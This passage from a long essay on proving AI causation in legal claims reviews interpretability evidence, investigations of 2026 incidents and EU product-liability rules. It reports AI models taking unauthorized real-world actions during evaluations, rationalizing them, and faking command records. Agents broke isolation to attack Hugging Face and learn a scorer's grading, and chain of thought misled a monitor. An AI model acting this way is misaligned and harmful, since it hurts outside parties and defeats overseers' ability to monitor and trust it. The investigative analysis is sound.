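Supporters of interpretability evidence can point out that courts admit fingerprint comparisons even though examiners make mistakes, but researchers have measured how often those mistakes occur. In a 2011 study by Bradford Ulery and colleagues, 169 examiners compared prints whose true sources the researchers knew. The examiners wrongly matched about 0.1 percent of the pairs that came from different people and wrongly excluded about 7.5 percent of the pairs that came from the same person. A lawyer can question a witness about those error rates. Courts also admitted bite-mark comparisons for decades without comparable evidence of accuracy, and some of the people convicted with their help were innocent. The history of forensic evidence therefore supports admitting imperfect methods when researchers have measured their error rates.

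Bazzani and Mossing have built a small version of such a measurement for one kind of cause. They gave Qwen3-8B a series of 31 multiple-choice questions, with a black square beside the right option in the first 30 and beside a wrong option in the last. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading square and asked again. The square had caused the mistake if the model then answered correctly, and had made no difference if it gave the same wrong answer. They repeated each version five times, dropped questions with inconsistent answers and used 438 cases of each kind. A judge model then had to tell the two kinds apart using the NLA's descriptions.

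Performance on this test stopped improving early in the NLAs' training, and changes that raised most of the other scores didn't help. The researchers suggest that activations may carry little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt. They cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that several tools for reading activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behavior.

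This is a problem for anyone who wants to use an NLA to show that a prompt caused an answer, particularly since the researchers established the truth just by editing the prompt and rerunning the model. In a dispute over whether the columnist instruction mattered, rerunning the man's prompt without it takes less work and is more reliable than using an NLA. The tools are more useful for identifying internal causes, which no edit to the prompt can isolate.

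A benchmark for internal causes could work like this:

1. Researchers plant a defect in a model, for example by training it on household manuals with dangerous recipes, and keep a copy without the defect.
2. They collect harmful answers from the altered model and rerun the same prompts on the copy to estimate how often the defect was necessary. They also keep harmful answers that the copy gives just as often, so that the defect is present but makes no difference.
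3. Experts who don't know which cases are which receive the weights, the prompt and the answer. They name a cause or report that they can't tell.
4. Other experts receive only the transcript and the ability to rerun the model, to show how much the internal evidence adds.
5. An organization that didn't build the tools scores the results, counting false attributions, missed causes and inconclusive reports separately.

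The benchmark would need many cases. An expert who made no false attributions in 300 cases without a relevant defect could claim, with 95 percent confidence, a false-attribution rate below about 1 percent. With no false attributions in only 30 such cases, the expert could claim only a rate below about 10 percent. The benchmark would also need long agentic runs and odd prompts, because a court could learn little about the failures that lead to lawsuits from a rate measured on short, ordinary questions.

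Planted defects may be easier to find than natural ones, so the measured rates would probably be optimistic. They also might not carry over to other models. Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B could identify a writer's native language better from an NLA's descriptions than from the writing itself, but Claude Opus 4.8 did well from the writing alone, so the tool could add much less. Outside researchers could build a first version on open models now, but in a dispute over a closed model, the developer would have to repeat the measurement on that model or let someone else do it.

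## An incident whose cause was diagnosed twice

During a security evaluation in 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the real internet that affected outside companies. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

Anthropic published two explanations of the incident, six weeks apart, and the second withdrew the main conclusion of the first. The company had the transcript, the model, its activations and its training records, which is far more than a claimant is likely to get. The case can therefore show what each kind of evidence adds when an investigator has all of them.

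### Two readings of one transcript

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) covered three incidents, each involving a different model, that the company had found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. Anthropic called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test, and an alignment failure is a model's failure to act as its developer intends. Anthropic argued that Mythos 5 had believed, arguably with good reason, that everything it reached was part of the exercise. As evidence, it cited the model's chain of thought, which kept describing the internet as simulated.

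The July account also contained evidence against its conclusion. Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would not be okay if the internet were real. It then argued that the internet must be simulated, partly because the systems it reached gave the year as 2026, which was the correct year. Anthropic wrote that the model's conduct fell short of ideal regardless of what it had believed, but did not change its diagnosis.

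Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew that diagnosis on September 9. The company conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now found two kinds of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness. The model interpreted evidence selectively, in ways that justified what it was doing, and it tended to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

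The September assessment also corrected a more hopeful claim about one of the other incidents, in which an unreleased research model identified its target as real and stopped. In July, Anthropic had cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond more appropriately. When Anthropic reran that model from the same point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of the runs, so the single original transcript had made the model look better than it was. If every ten actions brought a fresh 5.5 percent chance of stopping, the model would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. But it's also possible that most runs would never stop, and Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

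### What the new diagnosis does to responsibility

Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed off as intended, but it has changed its view of what the model did with the open connection. If the model made a reasonable mistake, the fault lies mainly with whoever set up the test and gave the model false information. If the evidence in front of the model should have corrected the mistake, the model has a defect that could appear in other settings, and the next question is how the developer trained it.

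Anthropic had both trained the model and run the test, in an environment built by an outside firm, Irregular. The new diagnosis therefore moved much of the responsibility from one part of Anthropic's work to another. The change would matter more if a customer had been running the model. Suppose a bank uses a model to test its defenses and accidentally leaves a connection open, and the model attacks another company. On the July account, that company would naturally hold the bank responsible. On the September account, both the company and the bank could argue that the developer supplied a model that explains away signs of danger.

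In law, "recklessness" usually means consciously taking an unjustified risk. Anthropic uses the word for a pattern of conduct, which an investigator can establish without proving that the model was aware of anything. The evidence about the model's conduct was much stronger than the evidence about its awareness.

### The same evidence, in and out of context

Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognize the signs that it was on the real internet. The researchers took the output returned after each of the model's actions and showed it alone to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In its written reasoning during the original run, the model clearly labeled the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1 percent of all actions. It treated the evidence as part of the simulation in 72 percent of cases and did not address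 the question in the other 27 percent.

The 27 percent shouldn't count against the model, because the copies had to answer a direct question and the original did not. But 79 and 72 add up to 151, so if both percentages cover the same outputs, the run must have treated at least 51 percent of those outputs as simulated when a fresh copy would have called them real.

This comparison doesn't prove bias by itself. The fresh copies saw each output without the preceding context, so they didn't know that the prompt had promised a simulation. A trainee pilot in a flight simulator is right to treat a convincing view of the runway as simulated, but someone who saw a photograph of that view without knowing its source would think it was real. If the July account is right, we would also expect the gap between 79 and 1 percent.

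A second test is harder to reconcile with that account. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to its plan, the model said they might in up to about 88 percent of its answers. That figure had dropped to about 15 percent by action 250 and was close to zero after about action 870, even while the model took its most harmful steps. The promise of a simulation was in the prompt throughout, and evidence that the internet was real kept accumulating, so neither can explain the decline. The drop to near zero came when the software replaced the long history with a summary, a step called compaction. After a second compaction, the figure jumped back to about 40 percent. The model's answers apparently depended on how its past work was described to it, as well as on the evidence.

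Mythos 5's answers also depended on how the question was phrased. It acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of answers under ordinary questioning and in 27 percent when the question promised that the answer would be a private note. When it admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It then retreated in 56 percent of cases, asserting that everything was certainly simulated, and stopped or limited its actions in only 7 percent. Anthropic concludes that at least one of two contradictory answers can't be an honest report of the model's beliefs. The model may instead have had no settled belief to report. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, and a court would face the same difficulty.

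### Changing the transcript and rerunning it

The most informative experiments tested the July account's causal claim directly. If Mythos 5 acted because it believed the internet was simulated, weakening that belief should make it act less often.

Anthropic reran the model from action 67, where it was about to commit to its plan, and added signs to the preceding text that the internet was real, such as genuine certificate information. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45 percent of runs. In reruns from action 58, before it had done anything harmful, it acted outside the test environment in 74 to 89 percent of runs, whatever the researchers inserted.

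The model's stated doubts therefore made little or no difference to its actions. It seems safe to assume that signs of a real target never caused the model to take an action it would not otherwise have taken. Under that assumption, the probability that clearer signs would have prevented the model's conduct is close to zero.

The model's belief that it was in a simulation still mattered. In another version, the researchers inserted a line stating that the system was live on the public internet and was not a replica. Mythos 5 then never pursued its original route, although in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan. The July account was therefore partly right, since the model would apparently have behaved differently if it had known for certain that the internet was real. But "it believed it was in a simulation" was an inadequate diagnosis, because the model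 went ahead as long as the evidence allowed it to call the internet simulated.

The researchers also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The effect depended heavily on where they put it:

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Reruns in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Every rerun without a reminder continued, so the right-hand column also gives the probability that the missing reminder was a but-for cause. That probability is 0.90 if the reminder would have come immediately before the action and 0.40 if it would have come three turns earlier. Whether the testers' omission meets the "more likely than not" standard therefore depends on when they would have given the reminder.

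In July, Anthropic had suggested that the model probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. The fading effect of the reminders makes that less certain. An instruction at the start might work better than the reminders because the model would not yet be committed to anything, or it might work worse because hundreds of actions would follow it. Some indirect evidence comes from simulated exercises that Anthropic built later, whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs. Those exercises used another model that tried to provoke bad behavior, so the figure is probably higher than in an ordinary test.

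### Different causes in different incidents

The same method gave different results for the other models. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one in its exercise, and its reasoning openly described the company as real. In reruns it acted against the company about 69 percent of the time. Adding a record that showed a long-established business lowered this only to 67 percent. Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut it to 23 percent, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. This model's belief about permission was the one that mattered. On the same assumptions as before, the probability that the missing notice was a but-for cause is (0.69 − 0.23) / 0.69, or about 0.67.

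The design of the test partly caused the research model's behavior. Its intended target had shut down automatically, and the model went looking for others. When Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model end a broken task without penalty, the model ended the task in every rerun within four turns of finding the target gone. In a fourth incident, which the first search had missed, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon an impossible task eight times, but a fault in the harness kept it going. An operational diagnosis still explains much of these two cases. The argument for blaming the model is strongest for Mythos 5.

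Anthropic also tested the effect of changing only the model. It gave other models the Mythos 5 transcript up to the moment of decision and let each take one turn. Mythos 5 declined to proceed in about 23 percent of reruns, its successor Mythos 5.1 in about 85 percent, and Claude Opus 5 in all of them. The probability that using Mythos 5 instead of Mythos 5.1 made the difference is therefore (0.77 − 0.15) / 0.77, or about 0.8. These results are good evidence that the open connection did not make the outcome inevitable.

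The result depends on the comparison chosen, as it did with the insurance files. On the research model's transcript, Opus 5 went ahead almost every time, as the original model did. A comparison with Opus 5 would therefore rule out the choice of model as a cause of this incident but identify it as a cause of the other. The test also lasted only one turn, and each of the newer models was continuing work that another model had begun.

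### What the internal evidence added

Anthropic applied two interpretability tools to the Mythos 5 run. The first, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a given word. The researchers used it to look for words of doubt, such as "probably" and "perhaps", in sentences where the model described its environment as simulated without hedging. The signal appeared at 11.6 percent of token positions, compared with 8.2 percent in a matched control, so about 70 percent of it would have appeared anyway.

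The second tool was a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in prose. The model explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these (19 percent), the autoencoder's description indicated that something was real, although nothing in the surrounding text suggested this.

The 19 percent figure is hard to interpret without a comparison. Anthropic could run the same NLA on Mythos 5 in exercises that really were simulated and that the model correctly described as simulated. If the NLA's descriptions still referred to something as real in 15 percent of actions, the 44 readings would mean very little. The word "real" is also ambiguous. One of Anthropic's examples describes a "real" page having loaded, which might mean only that the page worked.

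The NLA also produced signs of rationalization in 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. An answer counted if it had at least ten tokens with such signs in at least three of five NLA runs. One description referred to "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the NLA may simply have been describing the text, since the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation.

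The researchers ran a control on the research model. They found the signal in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not act against a real target and then carried on anyway. They found no reliable signal in answers where it accepted that the target was real and stopped. This shows that the NLA doesn't detect rationalization everywhere, but it doesn't rule out the harmless reading, because an answer that stops contains no argument for continuing. The control may also have been small, since the model stopped after only 15 of the answers in that experiment in which it promised to stop. If those were the whole control group, a signal that occurs in 10 of every 210 answers would be missing from all 15 about half the time by chance.

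Anthropic considers the white-box results inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. That is fair, because both tools only read the activations, so the results are associations. Anthropic doesn't report an intervention, such as strengthening the pattern behind "this is real" at action 67 to see whether the model still went ahead. This would test whether an unspoken doubt influenced the model's actions. Without such a test, the internal evidence helps assess whether the model's statements were sincere but provides little information about what caused its actions.

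### The search for a cause in training

If the fault was in the model, something in its training presumably caused it. Anthropic looked for a single root cause and didn't find one.

Reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, was the most obvious possible cause, but its rewards do not seem to have directly encouraged the biased reasoning. Although milder forms occurred in this stage, the share of Mythos 5's training episodes that a classifier flagged fell from 3.4 percent early on to about 2 percent late in the stage, and direct encouragement should have raised it. In about 0.025 percent of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behavior on the ground that its environment was simulated, which was true in training. Anthropic suggests that a model trained mostly in simulations may come to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. This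 explanation is plausible but untested.

A decision by Anthropic's staff is better documented. The company trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included exercises in which the task was made impossible and the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic left these out of the second version's training because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and also penalized unnecessary questions to the user. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released the second version. The company now says that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

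To check, the researchers returned to a point midway through training and trained a copy with a wider set of such exercises. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, the copy averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. The researchers intervened on training here, a step missing from the investigation into Claude's unexpected replies in Russian. The result supports a general claim that the exercises reduce biased reasoning, but it doesn't establish that leaving them out caused this incident. The two versions of Mythos 5 also differed in the penalty for asking questions, and a model that asks fewer questions might be less likely to check whether it has permission. Anthropic could also give the retrained copy the original transcript at action 67 and count how often it goes ahead, but it doesn't report having done so.

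The evidence about this decision came from company records and staff recollections, and finding it did not require reading activations. A claimant's lawyer would probably want those records more than any NLA description.

### Which evidence to trust

Surprisingly, Anthropic writes that it trusts chain of thought and follow-up answers the most of its methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less certain about resampling and interpretability, which are sensitive to technical details and leave more room for interpretation.

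Yet Anthropic had based the diagnosis it withdrew on the chain of thought, which also misled one of the company's automated monitors. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, because the written reasoning led it to rule out real harm. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 percent. Experience reading such text helps an investigator understand what a model wrote, but it can't show that the model acted for the reasons it gave.

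Anthropic has good reason to be cautious about resampling, because an inserted line never fits a transcript perfectly, another model has to invent the responses, and the earlier misbehavior remains in the text and may encourage more of it. But Anthropic also says it is most confident in results that compare conditions, such as the resampling experiments, because a classifier that is too strict or too lenient will distort both conditions in the same way. Testing a cause requires such a comparison. The written reasoning was most useful for deciding where to cut the transcript and what to change, and the reruns then tested the ideas it suggested.

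None of the input edits needed access to the weights, so anyone with the transcript, the same model version and permission to edit what the model had supposedly written could repeat them. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can build on its analysis. It has also signed an agreement giving METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, wide access to transcripts and staff for a review, initially for eight weeks. METR does not appear to have published any findings on these incidents yet.

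### Two investigations with less access

Two other investigations from the same summer show how important it is to be able to rerun the model. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where they work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

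| | Anthropic | Järviniemi and colleagues | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts with full reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes, with small gaps |
| Reruns of the main model | Yes | Yes, in simulated replications | No |
| Activations | Yes | No | No |
| Training records | Yes | No | No |

AISI deliberately allowed internet access, and it was testing a model that another organization had trained. AISI's *Incident Report* counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, so it usually stayed within bounds. AISI's first report listed possible causes in both the model and the test setup, including the model's persistence, the open connection, a faulty prompt in some runs and the lack of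 any instruction against such behavior. It also said that AISI could not be certain what the model had believed, a more cautious position than Anthropic had taken a few days earlier.

The software writes a summary when a transcript grows too long. For the later investigation, the researchers edited the summary from just before a key event, let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns, and had another program invent the responses so that nothing reached the internet. Their 16 edits suggested or stated that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked, that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 edits, it still continued in every sample.

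The researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. In this replication, the probability that the missing instruction was a but-for cause is therefore about 0.88, or at least about 0.69 after allowing for the small sample. So AISI's omission mattered, even though the model's response to the evidence was plainly defective. A court would have to divide responsibility between the two.

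Anthropic's single line about the live internet had stopped the original route every time, while AISI's 16 edits stopped nothing. The incidents differed, but the position of the text may also explain the contrast. Anthropic put its line directly before the action, while AISI's edits were in a summary of earlier work. In Anthropic's tests, reminders lost more than half their effect in three turns.

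Järviniemi and colleagues describe the model's behavior as a form of "motivated reasoning", much as Anthropic calls it biased. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about the target. For instance, Mythos 5 inferred that the target was an AI from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, which a human who uses such assistants would also have. Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. This suggests motivated reasoning, but the target was real, and bad arguments for a true conclusion are easier to overlook. The researchers' stronger argument is that Mythos 5 made more of these errors than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability can't explain them.

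The AISI team also ran 100 simulated scenarios with eight models. Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack on an outside party in 60 percent of samples, compared with 1 percent for Opus 5 and 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1. This is weaker evidence that the fault lay in Mythos 5 than it looks, because the newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test, and the team could not tell whether they were better aligned or better at recognizing tests. The same doubt applies to Anthropic's experiment in which other models took over the transcript.

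Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training which favored completing tasks was responsible, but describe their evidence as relatively indirect because they lacked information about the training. An investigator without activations could explain what the model responded to about as well as Anthropic did, but would need training records to find the decision about the omitted exercises. The two organizations shared findings throughout, so their agreement is less independent than it might appear, though each published conclusions that reflected badly on itself.

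### When nobody can rerun the model

The OpenAI incident was much larger. According to METR, about 1,200 copies of OpenAI's models that were meant to be isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent were copies of one model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype not intended for release.

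Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, but they could not query the main model. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and restricted research access, and that its own researchers could not use it either. Cutting off access to a model that took part in an attack is a sensible precaution, but it prevents the kind of experiment that changed Anthropic's diagnosis.

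The transcripts were good evidence of what happened. The investigators tried to trace a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the main message board. But in about 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent had at least once made it look as if it had run a different command from the one it ran. All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests, and a skillful fake would have been harder to find. Most transcripts were also so long that the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR reports that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and that one of its summaries did not make explicit that an agent's behavior was deceptive.

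METR's conclusions about why the agents acted are less certain. It found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer would grade their work, and that many had tasks that could not be solved as intended. The evidence for this motive is the agents' own reasoning and messages, the kind of evidence that had misled Anthropic in July. One reason to give it more weight here is that these agents wrote that the attack was out of scope and joined it anyway, whereas Mythos 5 made excuses for its conduct in its reasoning. The messages also show hundreds of agents working toward the same goal over several days, which is hard to reconcile with an invented motive.

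It is harder to establish how much the impossible tasks contributed. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks can't be solved as intended, and it makes sense that an agent given one of these would look for a way to cheat. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and METR's transcripts came almost entirely from those that had used the message board. Without transcripts from the others, nobody can say how much more often agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat than agents with solvable ones. An investigator with access to the model could have settled this by giving it both kinds of task and comparing the results.

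The investigation's scope, which OpenAI and METR had agreed in advance, did not include the cause in training. One researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why so many followed instructions from strangers on a message board. If that explanation is right, a decision by OpenAI contributed to the attack. An experimenter could test it by taking a message from another agent, attributing it to an unknown source, and seeing whether the model still obeyed, but only if someone had kept the model in a usable form.

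## Proving the cause of harm in a legal claim

Anthropic reran Mythos 5, read its activations and searched its training records before changing its diagnosis of the model. The man who mixed bleach with vinegar has only a transcript and his hospital records, yet he bears the burden of proof in court. The help he would get from better interpretability tools depends on what the law requires him to prove and who gets to run the tools.

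### Where opacity gets in the way

To win a negligence claim, the claimant has to show that the developer owed him a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, that he suffered harm, and that the failure caused the harm. The failure must be a but-for cause and also what American lawyers call a proximate cause, which usually means that a reasonable person could have foreseen harm of that kind. Under strict product liability, the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness, but he does have to prove that the product was defective, that he suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage.

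The man can prove much of his claim without looking inside the model. Hospital records prove the injury, and nobody is likely to dispute that chlorine gas caused it. Evidence of carelessness will mostly come from company records, as it did when Anthropic found the staff decision that probably contributed to Mythos 5's behavior. The hard step in negligence is connecting the carelessness to the model's answer. If the developer was careless to leave old household manuals in the training text, the man has to show that a model trained without them would probably have answered differently, and he can't show that from a transcript.

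In a product claim by a man injured after following a model's advice, a sensible lawyer would describe the defect by the model's outputs, because that is easier to prove. He can test whether the model tells people to make poisonous gas by asking it the same question five hundred times, and the link to his injury is short because he followed the advice. If he instead claims that a columnist persona suppressed the safety warnings, he has to prove something about the model's activations. Opacity becomes a problem again when the developer blames somebody else, such as the man for his prompt or another company that altered the model before offering it to him. Someone then has to work out which of several causes produced the answer.

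### Black boxes, intent and foresight

Bathaee (2018) argued in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* that the tests in American law were designed for human conduct and may fail when a machine-learning model makes the decisions. Intent is the simpler problem. A claim of market manipulation can require proof that a trader meant to influence prices. If the trader hands the decisions to a model and can't predict what it will do, the trader may not have had that intention, even if the model moves prices as a manipulator would have wanted.

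Bathaee argues that tests of causation fail in two ways. Proximate cause depends on what a reasonable person could have foreseen, but if even a model's creator can't foresee its behavior, a reasonable person can't either, and the test becomes an arbitrary cutoff. Other tests require a connection between the wrongful conduct and the harm. In Bathaee's example, an investor buys securities chosen by a model, including those of a company that lied about a research project. The investor has to prove that it relied on the lie. It can show that the model received financial figures that depended on the project, but the model may have given those figures no weight. If a person had made the choice, lawyers could have questioned her and read her emails.

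Bathaee distinguishes weak black boxes, whose inputs an expert can roughly rank by importance, from strong ones, whose inputs nobody can rank even roughly. Even a ranking might not establish causation in the investor's case, because an input that matters little on average can still determine a particular purchase.

The argument about connection is much weaker than it was in 2018, provided that somebody kept the model. An expert could test whether the false figures led it to buy by correcting them, rerunning the model many times and counting how often it still buys. This requires no interpretability, and Bathaee anticipated it, noting that an expert would need a snapshot of the model from when it made the decision. Experts can also change the model's internal activations, which extends the same approach to causes that no edit to the input can isolate.

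The argument about foresight has held up better, since explaining an answer afterward doesn't make it foreseeable beforehand. But if the developer could have run a tool before release and found the mechanism behind the bleach advice, a court might decide that the developer should have known about the danger. Better tools could therefore widen liability for negligence even if the rules of proof stay the same. They would help less in proving intent, because a model's activations don't show what the trader wanted. Bathaee suggests looking at the trader's conduct instead. A trader who watches a model repeatedly place and cancel orders, and does nothing about it, may be willfully blind to manipulation.

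Bathaee proposed that liability depend on how transparent a model is and how closely people supervise it, and opposed both minimum transparency standards and general strict liability. In a footnote to the investor example, Bathaee argued that shifting the burden of proof only moves the problem, because the other party then has to explain the same black box. This objection was strong in 2018. It is now weaker for short answers, which a developer can sometimes explain, but still strong for long agentic runs.

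*The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives* (Grozdanovski, 2024) argues that a fair trial over harm involving AI requires an explanation, after the event, of how the system works and why it made the harmful decision. Without one, the parties can't argue about the cause on equal terms. The paper examines court cases and two directives that the EU was then preparing. It concludes that the EU's rules on evidence mainly help litigants check whether a defendant complied with technical standards, which isn't enough for a fair trial.

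This argument is persuasive about what compliance documents leave out. A file might show that the developer tested its chatbot for dangerous household advice without showing why the chatbot gave the man some. But the law could let him win without that explanation, which is largely the EU's approach.

### The EU's presumptions

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were careless. It expressly counts software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

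Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law. As corrected in May 2026, it applies to products that enter the EU market or go into service after December 8, 2026, while a 1985 directive still governs older ones. A chatbot released in November 2026 would therefore fall under the old rules, but an update could bring it under the new ones, because the recitals (the explanatory passages before the articles) treat a substantial modification by software update as a new release on the day of the update (Council of the European Union, 2024).

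Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical or medically recognized psychological injury, damage to property that isn't purely for professional use, or loss of data that isn't for professional use. The man's injury would qualify. The woman whose luggage claim an insurer's model denied has lost money, which doesn't qualify by itself. The companies affected by Mythos 5 or by OpenAI's agents can't claim because they aren't individuals.

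Under Article 10, the claimant initially bears the burden of proving the defect, the damage and the causal link. Under Article 9, once the claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court must consider trade secrets and can restrict who sees them. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which would matter a good deal if the evidence were a file of model activations.

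Article 10 then sets out several rebuttable presumptions.

- **Failure to disclose.** The court presumes a defect if the defendant doesn't hand over evidence that Article 9 requires.
- **Breach of a safety rule.** The court presumes a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory rule meant to prevent this kind of damage. The recitals include products that lack a logging function required by law.
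- **Obvious malfunction.** The court presumes a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes.
- **Typical damage.** Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes the causal link if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
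- **Excessive difficulty.** The court presumes the defect, the causal link or both if, despite disclosure, the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving them, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. He must also show that what he can't fully prove is likely.

The man might not need the last of these. Advice to make chlorine gas is reasonably comparable to an exploding bottle, and asking a chatbot to write like a 1950s columnist is a foreseeable use. The developer would point out that the man told the chatbot to leave out safety warnings. But under the recitals, foreseeable use includes misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances, and leaving out a warning is different from recommending the mixture.

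The rule on excessive difficulty fits opaque models most closely. The Council of the European Union text gives the example of a causal link that the claimant could prove only by explaining "the inner workings of an AI system". The claimant has to argue that the difficulty exists, but doesn't have to prove it or describe the features that create it. The claimant then needs to show only that the defect or the link is likely, whereas national courts often require a high degree of probability. If a court ordinarily required a probability of 0.9 and treated anything above 0.5 as likely, a claimant whose evidence established a probability of 0.6 would win only with the presumption, and only if the developer didn't rebut it.

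### What the developer can prove in reply

Article 10 gives the defendant a right to rebut every presumption but doesn't specify how much evidence this takes. The Mississippi and Georgia railroad statutes differed on the same point. If a national court requires the developer to prove that there was no defect, the developer loses whenever the cause stays unclear. If raising serious doubt is enough, the claimant must again prove his case. According to the recitals, the rule on excessive difficulty is meant to avoid reversing the burden of proof. This fits the serious-doubt standard better, but the articles don't settle the question.

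The developer could also deny that the man faces excessive difficulty, or try to show that something else caused the answer. Suppose it reruns his prompt without the columnist instruction and the share of dangerous answers falls from 4 percent to almost nothing. That makes his prompt a but-for cause, but it doesn't rebut the defect, because people can reasonably expect a chatbot to avoid recommending toxic gas in any literary style. The finding could still cost him some or all of his compensation, since Article 13 allows a court to reduce or refuse it if the injured person was also at fault. A third party's conduct doesn't reduce the developer's liability to him.

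Article 11 lists separate defenses, each of which the defendant has to prove. A company whose model is a component of another company's chatbot can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the chatbot's design or from the other company's instructions. Rerunning the model with and without the other company's system prompt would provide good evidence on this.

Another defense depends directly on interpretability. A manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is objective, so a developer can't rely on its own ignorance if it never ran an available tool. The test also covers the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product, and a developer that hosts its own model normally keeps that control after release. A tool invented a year after release could therefore weaken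 the developer's defense. Member states may keep or adopt laws that remove this defense, subject to conditions.

The Commission's abandoned AI Liability Directive would have made fault-based claims, possibly including one like the luggage case, easier to prove. Besides its presumption of causation, it would have let judges ask AI companies for evidence, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* (2025). In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would probably drop the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement", as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports. It approved the withdrawal that July, and the European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025) made it official on October 6. The proposal had no successor as of September 2026, according to Bauer's *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026). Claimants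 who have to prove fault therefore still depend on national rules of evidence.

### If proof becomes easier, but only for the developer

The presumption for excessive difficulty exists because some facts are too hard for an injured person to prove. Article 10 concerns the difficulty that the claimant faces, after disclosure and in the circumstances of the case. If interpretability makes such facts provable, developers will argue that the presumption no longer applies. But a developer's ability to explain an answer in its own laboratory doesn't remove the presumption unless the claimant benefits from that ability too.

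| Who can run the tools | Likely effect under the directive |
|---|---|
| Nobody | The presumption remains available, and the developer will struggle to rebut it. |
| Only the developer, which withholds results it had to disclose | The court presumes a defect because of the failure to disclose. |
| Only the developer, which discloses a report | The presumption probably survives if the claimant can't test the report. The developer can use the report as rebuttal. |
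| The developer and the claimant's expert | The presumption weakens for claims that the tools can support. |
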